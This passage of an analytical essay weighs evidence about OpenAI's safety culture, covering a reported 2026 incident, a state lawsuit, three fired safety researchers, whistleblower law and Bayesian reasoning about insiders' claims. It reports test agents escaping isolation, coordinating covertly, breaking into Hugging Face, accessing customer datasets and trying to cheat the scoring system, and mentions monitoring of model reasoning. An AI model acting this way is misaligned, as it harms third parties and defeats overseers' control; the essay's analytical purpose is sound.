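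A fair test of the forecast would need to account for how much OpenAI uses its agents. If the company runs ten times as many agents and has three times as many incidents, each agent has become safer, but the public faces more incidents. Robinson's argument concerns the total number of incidents and the severity of the worst ones, so a falling rate per agent alone would not refute him.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

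In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

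OpenAI acknowledged on August 26 that its models had got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. It said the incident had not affected customer data. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for answers to the test. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement would have thought the incident less serious than it was.

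*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, the evaluation nonprofit that Cunningham joined, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title, they found that the agents had worked out a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

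Their report is strong evidence of what the agents did, because the investigators had access that no journalist had, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they marked. But the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, and three people could not have read all of that closely in six days. The investigators concentrated on July 7 to 13, a period that OpenAI had chosen. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash.

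The report's subject matters more to Robinson's argument than these limits do. The investigators set out to explain how the agents behaved and reasoned. Explaining why OpenAI's managers left the agents so poorly monitored would require budgets and internal messages from the spring, as well as interviews with the managers.

Robinson also describes a later episode, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the essay. OpenAI strengthened its security after the break-in, but its defenses soon failed again. A monitoring system raised the alarm without shutting the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the training run by hand. If this is accurate, it supports his argument about trial and error better than the July break-in does, because OpenAI had just had a painful lesson and the repair still wasn't good enough. The alarm log and the time of the shutdown would confirm or refute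 the account. It would also help to know whether anyone was responsible for watching the alarms at that hour.

### The two employees' warnings

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about the company's newest models. They worried that OpenAI was not monitoring the models appropriately while testing their abilities, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), whose reporters saw the messages. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time.

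This exchange is the closest to direct evidence about culture of anything published about the incident. It shows what happened when staff raised a safety problem, and the executives reportedly gave the launch schedule as their reason for not acting. The newspaper's word "ignored" isn't quite right, because by its own account the executives replied, so they knew about the concern and decided not to act on it. That could be worse than overlooking an email, or it could be defensible, depending on what they knew.

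OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to an automated summary that The Straits Times attached to its copy of the article. This general assurance doesn't address what the executives told the two employees.

To show that OpenAI cut corners, a critic would have to establish, among other things, how specific the warnings were. The reported concern was more specific than "We should monitor our models better," which a safety team could send every month, but less specific than "Nobody will notice if the agents in this test reach the internet," which identifies a gap that somebody could close. The concern was about monitoring during tests, and the later failure fits it closely, since by California's account OpenAI learned of the escape only when Hugging Face reported the attack. But the reporters looked for old warnings after they knew what had gone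 wrong. If executives had received 200 other warnings that spring about dangers that never materialized, two accurate ones would have been hard to pick out.

The newspaper says the warning went to top executives, which rules out the excuse that it got stuck with a junior manager. It would still help to know whether those executives included the people who ran security, and whether any of them told the board. It also matters whether they weighed the warning before going ahead, as it does for directors' oversight duties under Caremark.

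Executives would probably stress the cost of better monitoring. American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose better monitoring would have delayed a launch at a cost of $20 million and cut the chance of a break-in from 10% to 2%. If a break-in does $500 million of damage, the precaution prevents an expected $40 million of harm, and OpenAI should have paid for it. If a break-in does $100 million of damage, the benefit is only $8 million and the delay looks excessive. The calculation has to include harm to Hugging Face and its customers, which a manager with a launch date to meet might easily leave out. If engineers could have fixed the monitoring in an afternoon, the executives would have almost no defense.

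This category depends on what the rules required. If an OpenAI policy said that someone had to monitor agents throughout a dangerous test, then executives who knew that nobody was doing so and continued anyway were cutting a corner, whatever the fix would have cost. The California attorney general alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If no rule covered the subject, a critic would have to rely on accepted practice, which is hard to apply to experiments that few companies had ever run. The executives might then have made a reckless decision without breaching any safety standard that existed at the time. Comparing the emails with the relevant policy would probably settle the question.

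### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

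The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under its public nuisance law. It wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Even if each defendant committed 1,000 violations, the penalties would total only $5 million, so the court orders would probably affect OpenAI more.

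The most useful allegation for an outsider, as Xinhua reports it, is that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to the state. If both figures are right, the public had heard of at most a third of them. That would be deceptive if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list. It would be less serious if OpenAI had called them examples, or if the larger total included trivial cases, such as an agent that opened a file it shouldn't have and then stopped.

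The dates of those incidents would also help to show whether the attack was foreseeable. If agents had already escaped control 60 times by June, OpenAI could hardly have been surprised by another escape, although it might still not have expected hundreds of agents to attack another company. If most of the incidents came after July, or OpenAI found them only by searching its old records, they would be much weaker evidence of what executives should have expected in the spring.

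| Point | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and entered Hugging Face's systems | Documented | OpenAI and Hugging Face both acknowledge it |
| About 700 of 1,200 agents joined the attack | Documented | Wijk and colleagues investigated on site |
| Two employees had warned about weak monitoring | Documented | Reporters saw the emails, but the full text is not public |
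| Executives replied that testing had to stay on schedule | Reported | The New York Times |
| A later alarm went two and a half hours without a shutdown | Alleged | Robinson's essay, as retold in Chinese |
| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times and disclosed 27 cases | Alleged | California, citing OpenAI's own statements to investigators |
| OpenAI knew that its safeguards were inadequate | Alleged | California's complaint |
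| OpenAI's models are outrunning its ability to manage them | Denied | OpenAI's reply to Robinson |

### How much the incident supports Robinson

The evidence supports some parts of Robinson's judgement much better than others, and is strongest on haste. The executives' reported answer is what one would expect from his description of the company, and staff who tested GPT-4o in 2024 had complained of the same pressure. Those complaints concern different models, two years apart, and reached the public through different reporters. They make it fairly likely that OpenAI has repeatedly rushed safety work to meet launch dates, though not that it always does.

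The break-in confirms that serious failures happen, but OpenAI's defenders can accept this and still defend trial and error, because they claim that the company learns from its failures. The second failure, which came after the repairs, is therefore more damaging to their case, though it is also less well sourced. Nothing published about the incident gives evidence on whether OpenAI employs people from aviation or nuclear power.

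The break-in can't confirm Robinson's forecast, because it had already happened when he made it. He based the prediction on the incident, so counting the incident as proof would use the same fact twice. The same caution applies to the accounts of July. California's figure of 700 agents matches the one Wijk and colleagues published in August, and the attorney general's office announced its investigation only after their report came out. The lawsuit isn't an independent count of the agents, though it may add evidence about OpenAI's policies and undisclosed incidents.

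Other labs have had similar trouble. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A single incident is therefore weak evidence of anything distinctive about OpenAI. Suppose a lab with a broken culture has a 50% chance of a serious incident in a given year, a lab with a sound culture has a 20% chance, and we initially think a lab is equally likely to have either culture. After one incident, the chance that its culture is broken rises to about 71%. But if these models are so hard to contain that even a sound lab has a 40% chance of an incident, it rises only to about 56%. Robinson, who criticized the industry as well as OpenAI, might answer that all of it is careless.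 The incidents would then support a judgement about AI companies in general, and he would need other evidence to show that OpenAI is worse than the rest.

The severity of the attack doesn't remove this difficulty. The damage an incident does depends partly on luck, such as which company's systems the agents reach and how soon somebody notices. A careful lab can therefore cause more damage in one week than a careless one does in years. OpenAI is also too large to have one set of habits. The people who run cyberattack tests may work differently from those who test for biological risks, and both groups may have better or worse managers than they had a year ago.

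At least one OpenAI appointment is evidence against the idea that the company is indifferent to warnings. On September 9 Paul Christiano, who once led its alignment research, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee with final authority over safety decisions, according to 华尔街见闻. When he joined, he wrote that the rapid growth of AI's abilities carried a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future, a remark Robinson cited in his essay. The remark supports Robinson's view of the danger, but not his judgement of OpenAI's culture. Christiano's appointment would be stronger evidence against that judgement if it led to a delay that executives didn't want.

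Better evidence would cover many decisions, including those that led to no accident. Researchers who study safety in hospitals and factories often survey the staff for this reason. At OpenAI, an investigator could collect every written safety warning from the first half of 2026, see who received each one, and count how many changed a test or a launch date. If executives acted on most of them, the two emails about monitoring would look like a grave exception. If they overrode nearly all of them to keep to the schedule, Robinson's description would be hard to dispute. METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. But its central questions concern the agents' motives, so a study of the managers would have to go further. California's lawsuit may produce this evidence sooner, because the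 state can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over its internal messages, although a settlement could keep most of them private.

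## The three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the company fired them around October 1, 2026, within days of Robinson's essay. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They denied it and said the accusation was a pretext for removing people who put safety first. Both sides allege misconduct, so OpenAI has to meet the same standard of proof as the researchers.

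### How the dispute unfolded

News of the firings broke on October 1 in The Wall Street Journal, which reported that OpenAI accused the researchers of passing confidential information to an outside group working on AI safety. The article initially named nobody, but the newspaper later identified the three through anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the departures that day. It said the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

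On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They defended their conduct and urged OpenAI to stop making its models harder to monitor and to keep its promise to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Balesni wrote separately that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

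OpenAI answered on X the next day. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company's claim that it found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI denied that it had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave reporters an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations. The company said it had circulated the memo on October 7. Judging by the memo, the two sides hardly disagree about strategy, but they dispute what the three did and why they lost their jobs.

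Later that month a more specific reason emerged. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes both this and a letter that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent to Sam Altman on October 29. The Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked for answers by November 13. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, so they evidently didn't know whether the three were whistleblowers.

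### What each researcher says happened

OpenAI's statements in October described the three as a group and did not say what each had done. The individual reasons come from the researchers' own posts, quoted by NPR and by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer | Records that would settle it |
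|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He was the technical contact for METR's investigation, and "Talking to METR was my job" | His messages to METR, and the rules in force when he sent each one |
| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He removed sensitive details before sharing materials, and kept his managers informed | The materials before and after his edits, and his managers' replies |
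| Jasmine Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she reported an accidental click within minutes | Mail server logs, her requests to the IT department and her message to the executive |

Korbak's job explains why he talked to METR, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had authorized everything he said. A contact person might have permission to send logs of the agents' behavior but not to describe an unreleased model. The three also wrote that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the investigation. If so, OpenAI might have judged a message that was acceptable in July by a rule it introduced in August. Only dated copies of the messages and the policies could show whether it did. METR has its half of the correspondence, but it declined to comment to NPR on the firings.

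Korbak says that he heard no other reason and that OpenAI put nothing in writing. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that this work was part of the problem. Both statements could be accurate if the manager who dismissed Korbak left something out, or if only Korbak's colleagues committed the other violations. Notes from the meeting and the investigators' findings from before it would help determine which explanation is right.

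Balesni's work was harder to separate from company secrets. Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other programs can read it for signs that the model is planning to cheat. Some new designs might move more of the reasoning into a form that nobody can read. A lab that refused to use such a design could fall behind its rivals, so Balesni was working with other companies on commitments that would bind them all. Negotiating limits on a design is difficult without discussing designs, and Balesni's counterparts worked for competitors.

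He wrote on X that he "never shared company IP". Korbak and colleagues say in their letter that he coordinated with board members and top executives and understood that senior people supported the work. But senior people can support a project without approving a particular document. By his own account he shared edited materials, so the open questions are whether those materials still contained anything sensitive and whether someone with the authority to clear them had done so.

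Whether the sharing was justified depends partly on the type of information. A warning that a model's reasoning is becoming unreadable alerts outsiders to a danger, while a plan of the company's computer systems could help a thief. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. This supports OpenAI's side, since companies have good reason to guard such details. But someone investigating how agents escaped from one system into another would need to know how the systems were connected, so the same details could be a legitimate part of a safety investigation.

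Wang's account is the easiest to check because the events she describes would have left dated records on OpenAI's computers. She says that she asked for her access to end when she no longer needed it, that the IT department failed to remove it, and that the executive's messages appeared in her inbox with nothing to distinguish them from her own. It would be hard to call her conduct a pattern of misconduct if the logs show that she opened one sensitive message and reported it to the executive a few minutes later, but her explanation fails if they show that she opened forty. OpenAI may also have meant that the three cases together formed a pattern, in which case the phrase is little evidence about any one of them.

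The researchers also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on September 1 about supposed new OpenAI designs that were harder to monitor. They argued that the article had damaged their efforts to agree on limits with other companies. That is a plausible reason not to leak, although someone else in their position might have hoped publicity would pressure OpenAI to act. They also said that OpenAI had never raised with them a rumor about a shared board-level memo. Outsiders can't hold against them an accusation that circulates only as office gossip.

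### Whether OpenAI retaliated

A retaliation claim depends on the employer's motive, so establishing whether the researchers broke a rule would not settle it. They could have broken one and still be right that OpenAI would have overlooked the breach in a less troublesome employee, or they could have broken none and been fired because an investigator made an honest mistake.

All three had publicly raised safety concerns or called for slower AI development in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). This alone is weak evidence of retaliation. The researchers wrote in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for pacing AI development, so a company that wanted to punish people for that view would have had hundreds of other employees to choose from.

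The claim is more plausible if OpenAI objected to their closeness to outside groups. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which had embarrassed the company, and they lost their jobs in the same week that California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena. OpenAI had an obvious reason to want fewer people talking, but also to avoid firing safety researchers while regulators were watching, unless it believed it had a strong case. Staff who worked most closely with outsiders also had the most opportunities to mishandle information, so an honest investigation would probably have reached them first.

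The best evidence would come from comparing the three with other employees. The researchers' case would be strong if OpenAI had found ten people who used disappearing messages with outside contacts and dismissed only those who worked on safety, but weak if it had dismissed salespeople and engineers for the same thing. The date and cause of the investigation also matter, because an inquiry that began after a researcher annoyed an executive would look more like retaliation than one that began as an ordinary search for The Information's source.

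The Signal chats used disappearing messages, which can hide a leak, but people who study computer security often turn them on for everything. The setting doesn't show what anyone wrote, and it may have deleted messages that would have cleared the researchers. Greenblatt's recollection could supply some of what is missing, though he is not a neutral witness. If OpenAI required staff to preserve work messages, turning on the setting might itself have been a violation, whatever the chats contained.

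OpenAI gives up little by agreeing with the recommendations until it acts on them. The researchers feared that their firing would become an excuse to end METR's work or restrict outside auditors. Outsiders can test this forecast fairly soon, because OpenAI said on October 9 that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. Signing generous contracts would count against the fear but would not show why OpenAI had fired the three.

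Their complaint about a chilling effect doesn't depend on the motive for the firings, because even a justified dismissal can frighten colleagues who don't know which rule the person broke. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, which it could do without revealing anything about the case.

### What to infer when one side gives no details

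The researchers have given dates, job descriptions and a sequence of events, while OpenAI has mostly given conclusions. This difference is little reason to believe the researchers over OpenAI, because employers rarely explain firings. Publishing a former employee's conduct can invade their privacy or lead to a defamation suit, and describing leaked trade secrets can disclose them again. American courts may also treat an employer's changing explanations as a sign of pretext, so lawyers often advise a company to say as little as possible before a lawsuit.

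How much a reader should infer from a company's silence about alleged misconduct depends on how strong the company's other reasons for staying silent are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies with solid evidence publish details 30% of the time and companies with weak cases publish some 10% of the time. A reader who started with a 50% chance that the evidence was solid should lower it only to about 44% after silence. If nothing discouraged companies from speaking, and those with solid evidence published it 90% of the time while the rate for weak cases stayed at 10%, silence would lower the chance to 10%.

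Trade secrets explain why OpenAI would not publish a message about its infrastructure. Bot Mutiny recounts that OpenAI also gave TechCrunch no direct answer about which policies the researchers had violated. Trade secrets don't explain that, since the title of a policy is unlikely to help a competitor. Privacy can't explain why OpenAI withheld the details from the researchers themselves, who invited it to send them its specific concerns. Fear of litigation or a weak case against the researchers could explain all of these omissions.

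OpenAI announced a "pattern of misconduct" and a breach of trust, which damaged three people's reputations and left them to guess at the particulars. A company that publishes the verdict of its own investigation should expect outsiders to discount it until they see some of the evidence. Saying only that it couldn't discuss individual employees would have given readers less reason to ask for proof.

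The researchers were selective too. They quoted none of the disputed messages, and their letter doesn't mention Signal, although they presumably knew by then whether OpenAI had searched their phones. They also chose some words carefully, writing that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies and that Balesni acted within the company's "norms", neither of which is quite a denial that they broke a written rule. They may have had legal reasons for this caution, as OpenAI may have had for its own. But their most credible statements are the ones OpenAI could easily disprove, such as Wang's about the IT requests, since the company has the logs and a false claim would be reckless.

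### What California's law protects

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, thought the three probably had no whistleblower protection for what OpenAI reportedly accused them of. In a post that Nolan quotes, he explained that California protects employees who report to the government, law enforcement or people inside their company, but not those who disclose information to private groups or the press. He withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had treated them fairly.

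California's SB 53, whose whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026, protects "covered employees" of frontier developers, meaning staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak and Balesni very likely qualified, and Wang, who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, probably did too. An economist such as Cunningham probably would not, although the state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected illegality.

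The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a researcher who told the attorney general that a lab had lied about such a risk would be reporting a violation. OpenAI's statements about why it fired three people probably fall outside that ban, even if they were false, because they concern employment.

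Under SB 53, the researcher can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. That list does not include METR, Redwood Research or the staff of rival labs, so the law would not protect Korbak's messages to METR, whatever their contents. If he had also warned his manager about a catastrophic danger, the law would protect that warning, and he could argue that OpenAI had fired him for it.

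An employee who sues under SB 53 first has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The researchers' October letter can't be that report, because they wrote it after they were fired. If they identified an earlier report and showed that it probably contributed, OpenAI would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. To do that, it would have to produce the messages, logs and policies that it has not published.

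Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. A private organization does not have to protect a company's secrets the way a government agency does, and an employee could give valuable designs to a friend and call it a safety disclosure. However, METR can analyze an agent's logs in ways that few government offices can, and OpenAI had invited METR in. A narrower rule could protect disclosures only to evaluators the lab has already approved, under an agreement that forbids them from passing on trade secrets.

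### The federal proposal

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and more kinds of danger.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff of frontier developers who handle critical safety risks | Employees and independent contractors, including former ones |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
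| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside with the power to act | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone inside with the power to act |
| Standing | In force | A bill, which the Senate referred to committee on its introduction |

The bill has no threshold of 50 casualties, so it would suit a researcher who feared a smaller attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would also expressly protect someone who took evidence to a member of Congress such as Casar. But like SB 53, it would not have protected messages to METR, and it would have no effect unless Congress passed it.

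### How the law shapes departing accounts

Neither measure protects an employee for arguing that a lab has chosen a bad strategy. An employee who says only "We are moving too fast" reports no violation and identifies no specific danger. An employee with that worry therefore has good reason to look for a way to express it as a report of a violation and a specific danger, such as "Nobody is watching the agents during cyberattack tests, and our published framework requires it."

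This is often useful because it makes people find the document or date behind a general unease. It can also tempt them to present a disagreement over priorities as a breach of the rules. A complaint isn't necessarily more serious because it uses the words of a statute, since a lawyer may have chosen them. Companies may be similarly tempted. A lab that wants to get rid of a critic can't lawfully fire them for a protected warning, but it can cite how they handled information, and almost anyone who works with outside evaluators will have sent a message that someone could question.

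The rules on who can receive protected reports also affect which accounts the public hears. A researcher who knows of a skipped test is safest reporting it to the attorney general or a manager, and might never mention it in public. SB 53 bars contracts that prevent such reports, but it doesn't allow former employees to publish confidential documents. Resignation letters are therefore often limited to material that needs no protection, such as a disagreement over strategy or a general remark about values.

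## How far each kind of claim should move an outsider

An outsider may want to know whether a lab behaved wrongly and whether its course is dangerous. Either can be true without the other. A lab might keep every promise while building something that nobody can control, or it might lie about a test of a harmless model. A customer deciding whether to trust a lab's safety reports cares mostly about its conduct, while a legislator deciding whether to slow the whole industry cares mostly about the danger.

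### Conduct and danger

A strategic disagreement is mainly evidence about danger. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, so his posts give readers almost no reason to think that it broke a rule. He could still be right that the race is reckless, but his argument for that should count for more than the fact that an insider believes it. Many researchers at frontier labs had already said they feared a catastrophe, so a new fact about how rivals would respond to a slowdown could change an outsider's view much more than hearing the same fear from one more researcher.

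A confirmed broken promise is mainly evidence about conduct. If OpenAI's records showed that it had broken the pledge behind Leike's complaint about compute, readers would have reason to trust its commitments less. But they would learn little about how dangerous its models are, because nobody knows what the researchers would have found with the missing compute.

Deception matters to both questions because outsiders get most of their information about a model's risks from the company that built it. A reader might start with a 10% estimate that a new model could help someone make a weapon, then lower it to 3% after seeing the lab's reassuring test results. If the lab lied about those tests, the reader should go back to about 10%, or somewhat higher, since the lab may have had a bad result to hide, though the lie doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

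How far a claim of corner-cutting should move an outsider depends on which step the lab skipped. Skipping a required test that no model has come close to failing is a breach that adds little danger, while skipping the only test for a dangerous ability adds much more, even if the lab's rules treat the two tests alike.

It helps to keep a separate estimate for each question. Otherwise, someone who thinks AI development is reckless may believe any accusation against a lab, and someone who admires the lab's mission may dismiss a documented breach.

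### A worked example

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence should change an estimate. The rule is Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds describe what the reader believed before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds describe what the reader should believe after seeing it. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

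The numbers in this example are illustrative. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab skipped a required safety review in the past year. Then the head of one of its testing teams resigns and writes that the launch date always takes priority over safety. People in her position might write this 40% of the time if the lab had skipped a review and 20% of the time if it hadn't, since staff at careful companies also feel rushed. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and the probability rises to 33%.

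If she writes instead that the lab released the March model without the outside review its rules require, the ratio should be higher. She might make such an allegation 30% of the time if the lab had skipped a review, and 5% of the time, by mistake or out of malice, if it hadn't. The ratio is then 6, which raises the odds to 1.5 and the probability to 60%.

| What the reader has learned | Latest likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
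|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 0.25 | 20% |
| A culture complaint | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| A specific allegation that nobody has checked | 6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| The specific allegation, then a general denial | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| The specific allegation, then a convincing rebuttal | 1/6 | 0.25 | 20% |
| The specific allegation, then confirmation | 20 | 30 | 97% |

A lab might convincingly rebut the claim with the outside reviewers' signed report, dated before the launch. If a lab that had skipped nothing could produce such a report 60% of the time, and a lab that had skipped a review could do so only 10% of the time, the ratio is 1/6 and the reader's estimate falls from 60% back to 20%. Careful and careless labs would both say that they take safety seriously, so that statement has a ratio of about 1 and leaves the estimate at 60%.

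An unchecked allegation deserves less weight than a confirmed one because it could be mistaken in several ways, which is why its likelihood ratio is only 6. The researcher might have misread a date or confused two versions of the model, or the reviewers might have reported to a colleague without her knowledge. If the outside reviewers confirm that they never received the model, that rules out most of these explanations. Their confirmation adds a further likelihood ratio of 20, which raises the probability that the allegation is true to 97%.

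Two reasonable readers can still disagree after hearing the same allegation. With a likelihood ratio of 6, a reader who started at 5% should end at about 24%, and one who started at 50% should end at about 86%. Readers should base their starting point on how often comparable companies skip such steps, and should use the same one for OpenAI and Anthropic unless they have a reason, other than disliking one company's chief executive, to treat them differently.

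Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several accounts is valid only if the accounts are independent. Two researchers who separately noticed the missing review would raise the odds from 0.25 to 9, a probability of 90%. If one of them had only heard about it from the other, the probability should stay near 60%.

A single harsh account is also weaker evidence when many people have left. Suppose 100 people leave a lab in a year, and each has a 2% chance of writing a harsh public account if the lab follows its rules and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one harsh account is about 87% if the lab follows its rules and nearly 100% if it doesn't. The ratio is only about 1.15, which would raise the reader's probability that the lab breaks its rules from 20% to 22%. Ten harsh accounts would be strong evidence, because a lab that follows its rules should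 produce about two. A ratio of 2 therefore suits someone whose opinion the reader would have wanted anyway, such as the head of a testing team, better than whichever leaver happens to attract attention.

### The case for specific claims

Specific claims are riskier to make than vague ones. A researcher who writes that a review never took place could be discredited, and perhaps lose a lawsuit, if the lab publishes the review. She risks much less by writing that the leaders don't care about safety, so she can be careless about it. The risk of being caught discourages false claims only if a record exists, someone can get hold of it, and the speaker would suffer for being wrong. Murati's testimony about the safety board met these conditions unusually well, because she described a particular conversation under oath and a colleague had left a written message about it. An anonymous source who describes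 a conversation with no other witness risks very little.

Specific claims are also fairer to the lab. In the worked example, a lab that completed its March review could bring the reader back to 20% by publishing a record of it. If the lab faced only the culture complaint, it would have no such document to publish, and the reader would stay at 33%. Someone who gives culture complaints a lot of weight will therefore suspect some innocent labs that have no way to clear themselves.

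A specific claim can also become more valuable with time. Kokotajlo's secondhand story about Bing named a product and a country, so Microsoft could check it, and the company eventually admitted the main facts. No later discovery could have confirmed his remark about reckless racing in the same way.

Readers should hold companies to the same standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra works for METR but was giving a personal view. A lab that calls its own culture careful is also making a culture judgement, and it has a stronger interest in the answer than most of its former employees do.

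### What specific claims miss

Critics choose which incidents to describe, so confirming a report can show that a lab broke a rule without showing how often. If one lab skipped 1 of its 50 required reviews last year and another skipped 10 of 50, a researcher leaving either lab could truthfully report a skipped review. To compare the labs, readers need the total number of required reviews and the number skipped at each, which one departing researcher may not know.

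A specific claim can also be true but trivial. Anthropic disclosed that it once finished some evaluations three days after its deadline, so anyone can verify that. It matters far more for safety whether its testers feel able to report a bad result the week before a launch, but nobody logs that. People who accept only checkable claims will learn much more about dates and budgets, which companies record, than about how managers treat people who bring bad news.

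The most serious objection to discounting vague accounts is that accounts contain the fewest specifics where secrecy is strictest. Confidentiality agreements cover the documents in which Sharma says he was more specific, and SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers but not to the public. If readers dismissed every account without specifics, a lab could improve its reputation by writing stricter confidentiality agreements. A vague account deserves less weight if its author could have spoken freely than if adding details would have risked a lawsuit.

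Detail can also persuade people more than it should. An anecdote with a date, a meeting room and a quoted remark sounds more credible than a bare assertion, although each added detail could be wrong. If three details each have a 90% chance of being accurate, and errors are independent, there is about a 73% chance that all three are. A reader should check the detail that the accusation depends on, such as whether a review took place, rather than which room it was in.

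### Evidence from safety-climate research

The best argument for taking culture judgements seriously comes from research on accidents in factories, hospitals and other workplaces. Researchers use the term safety climate for workers' shared view of how seriously their workplace takes safety. They measure it with questionnaires on topics such as whether managers act on hazards and whether the workload forces people to take shortcuts. *How it safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) cites several meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others) and calls safety climate a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes.

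Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined 90 published studies of people in jobs as varied as steelmaking, hazardous waste work and fishing. They excluded driving accidents and separated each worker's own perception of safety from group climate. For group climate, they required either close agreement among the workers in a group or data about the group as a whole, such as a supervisor's rating.

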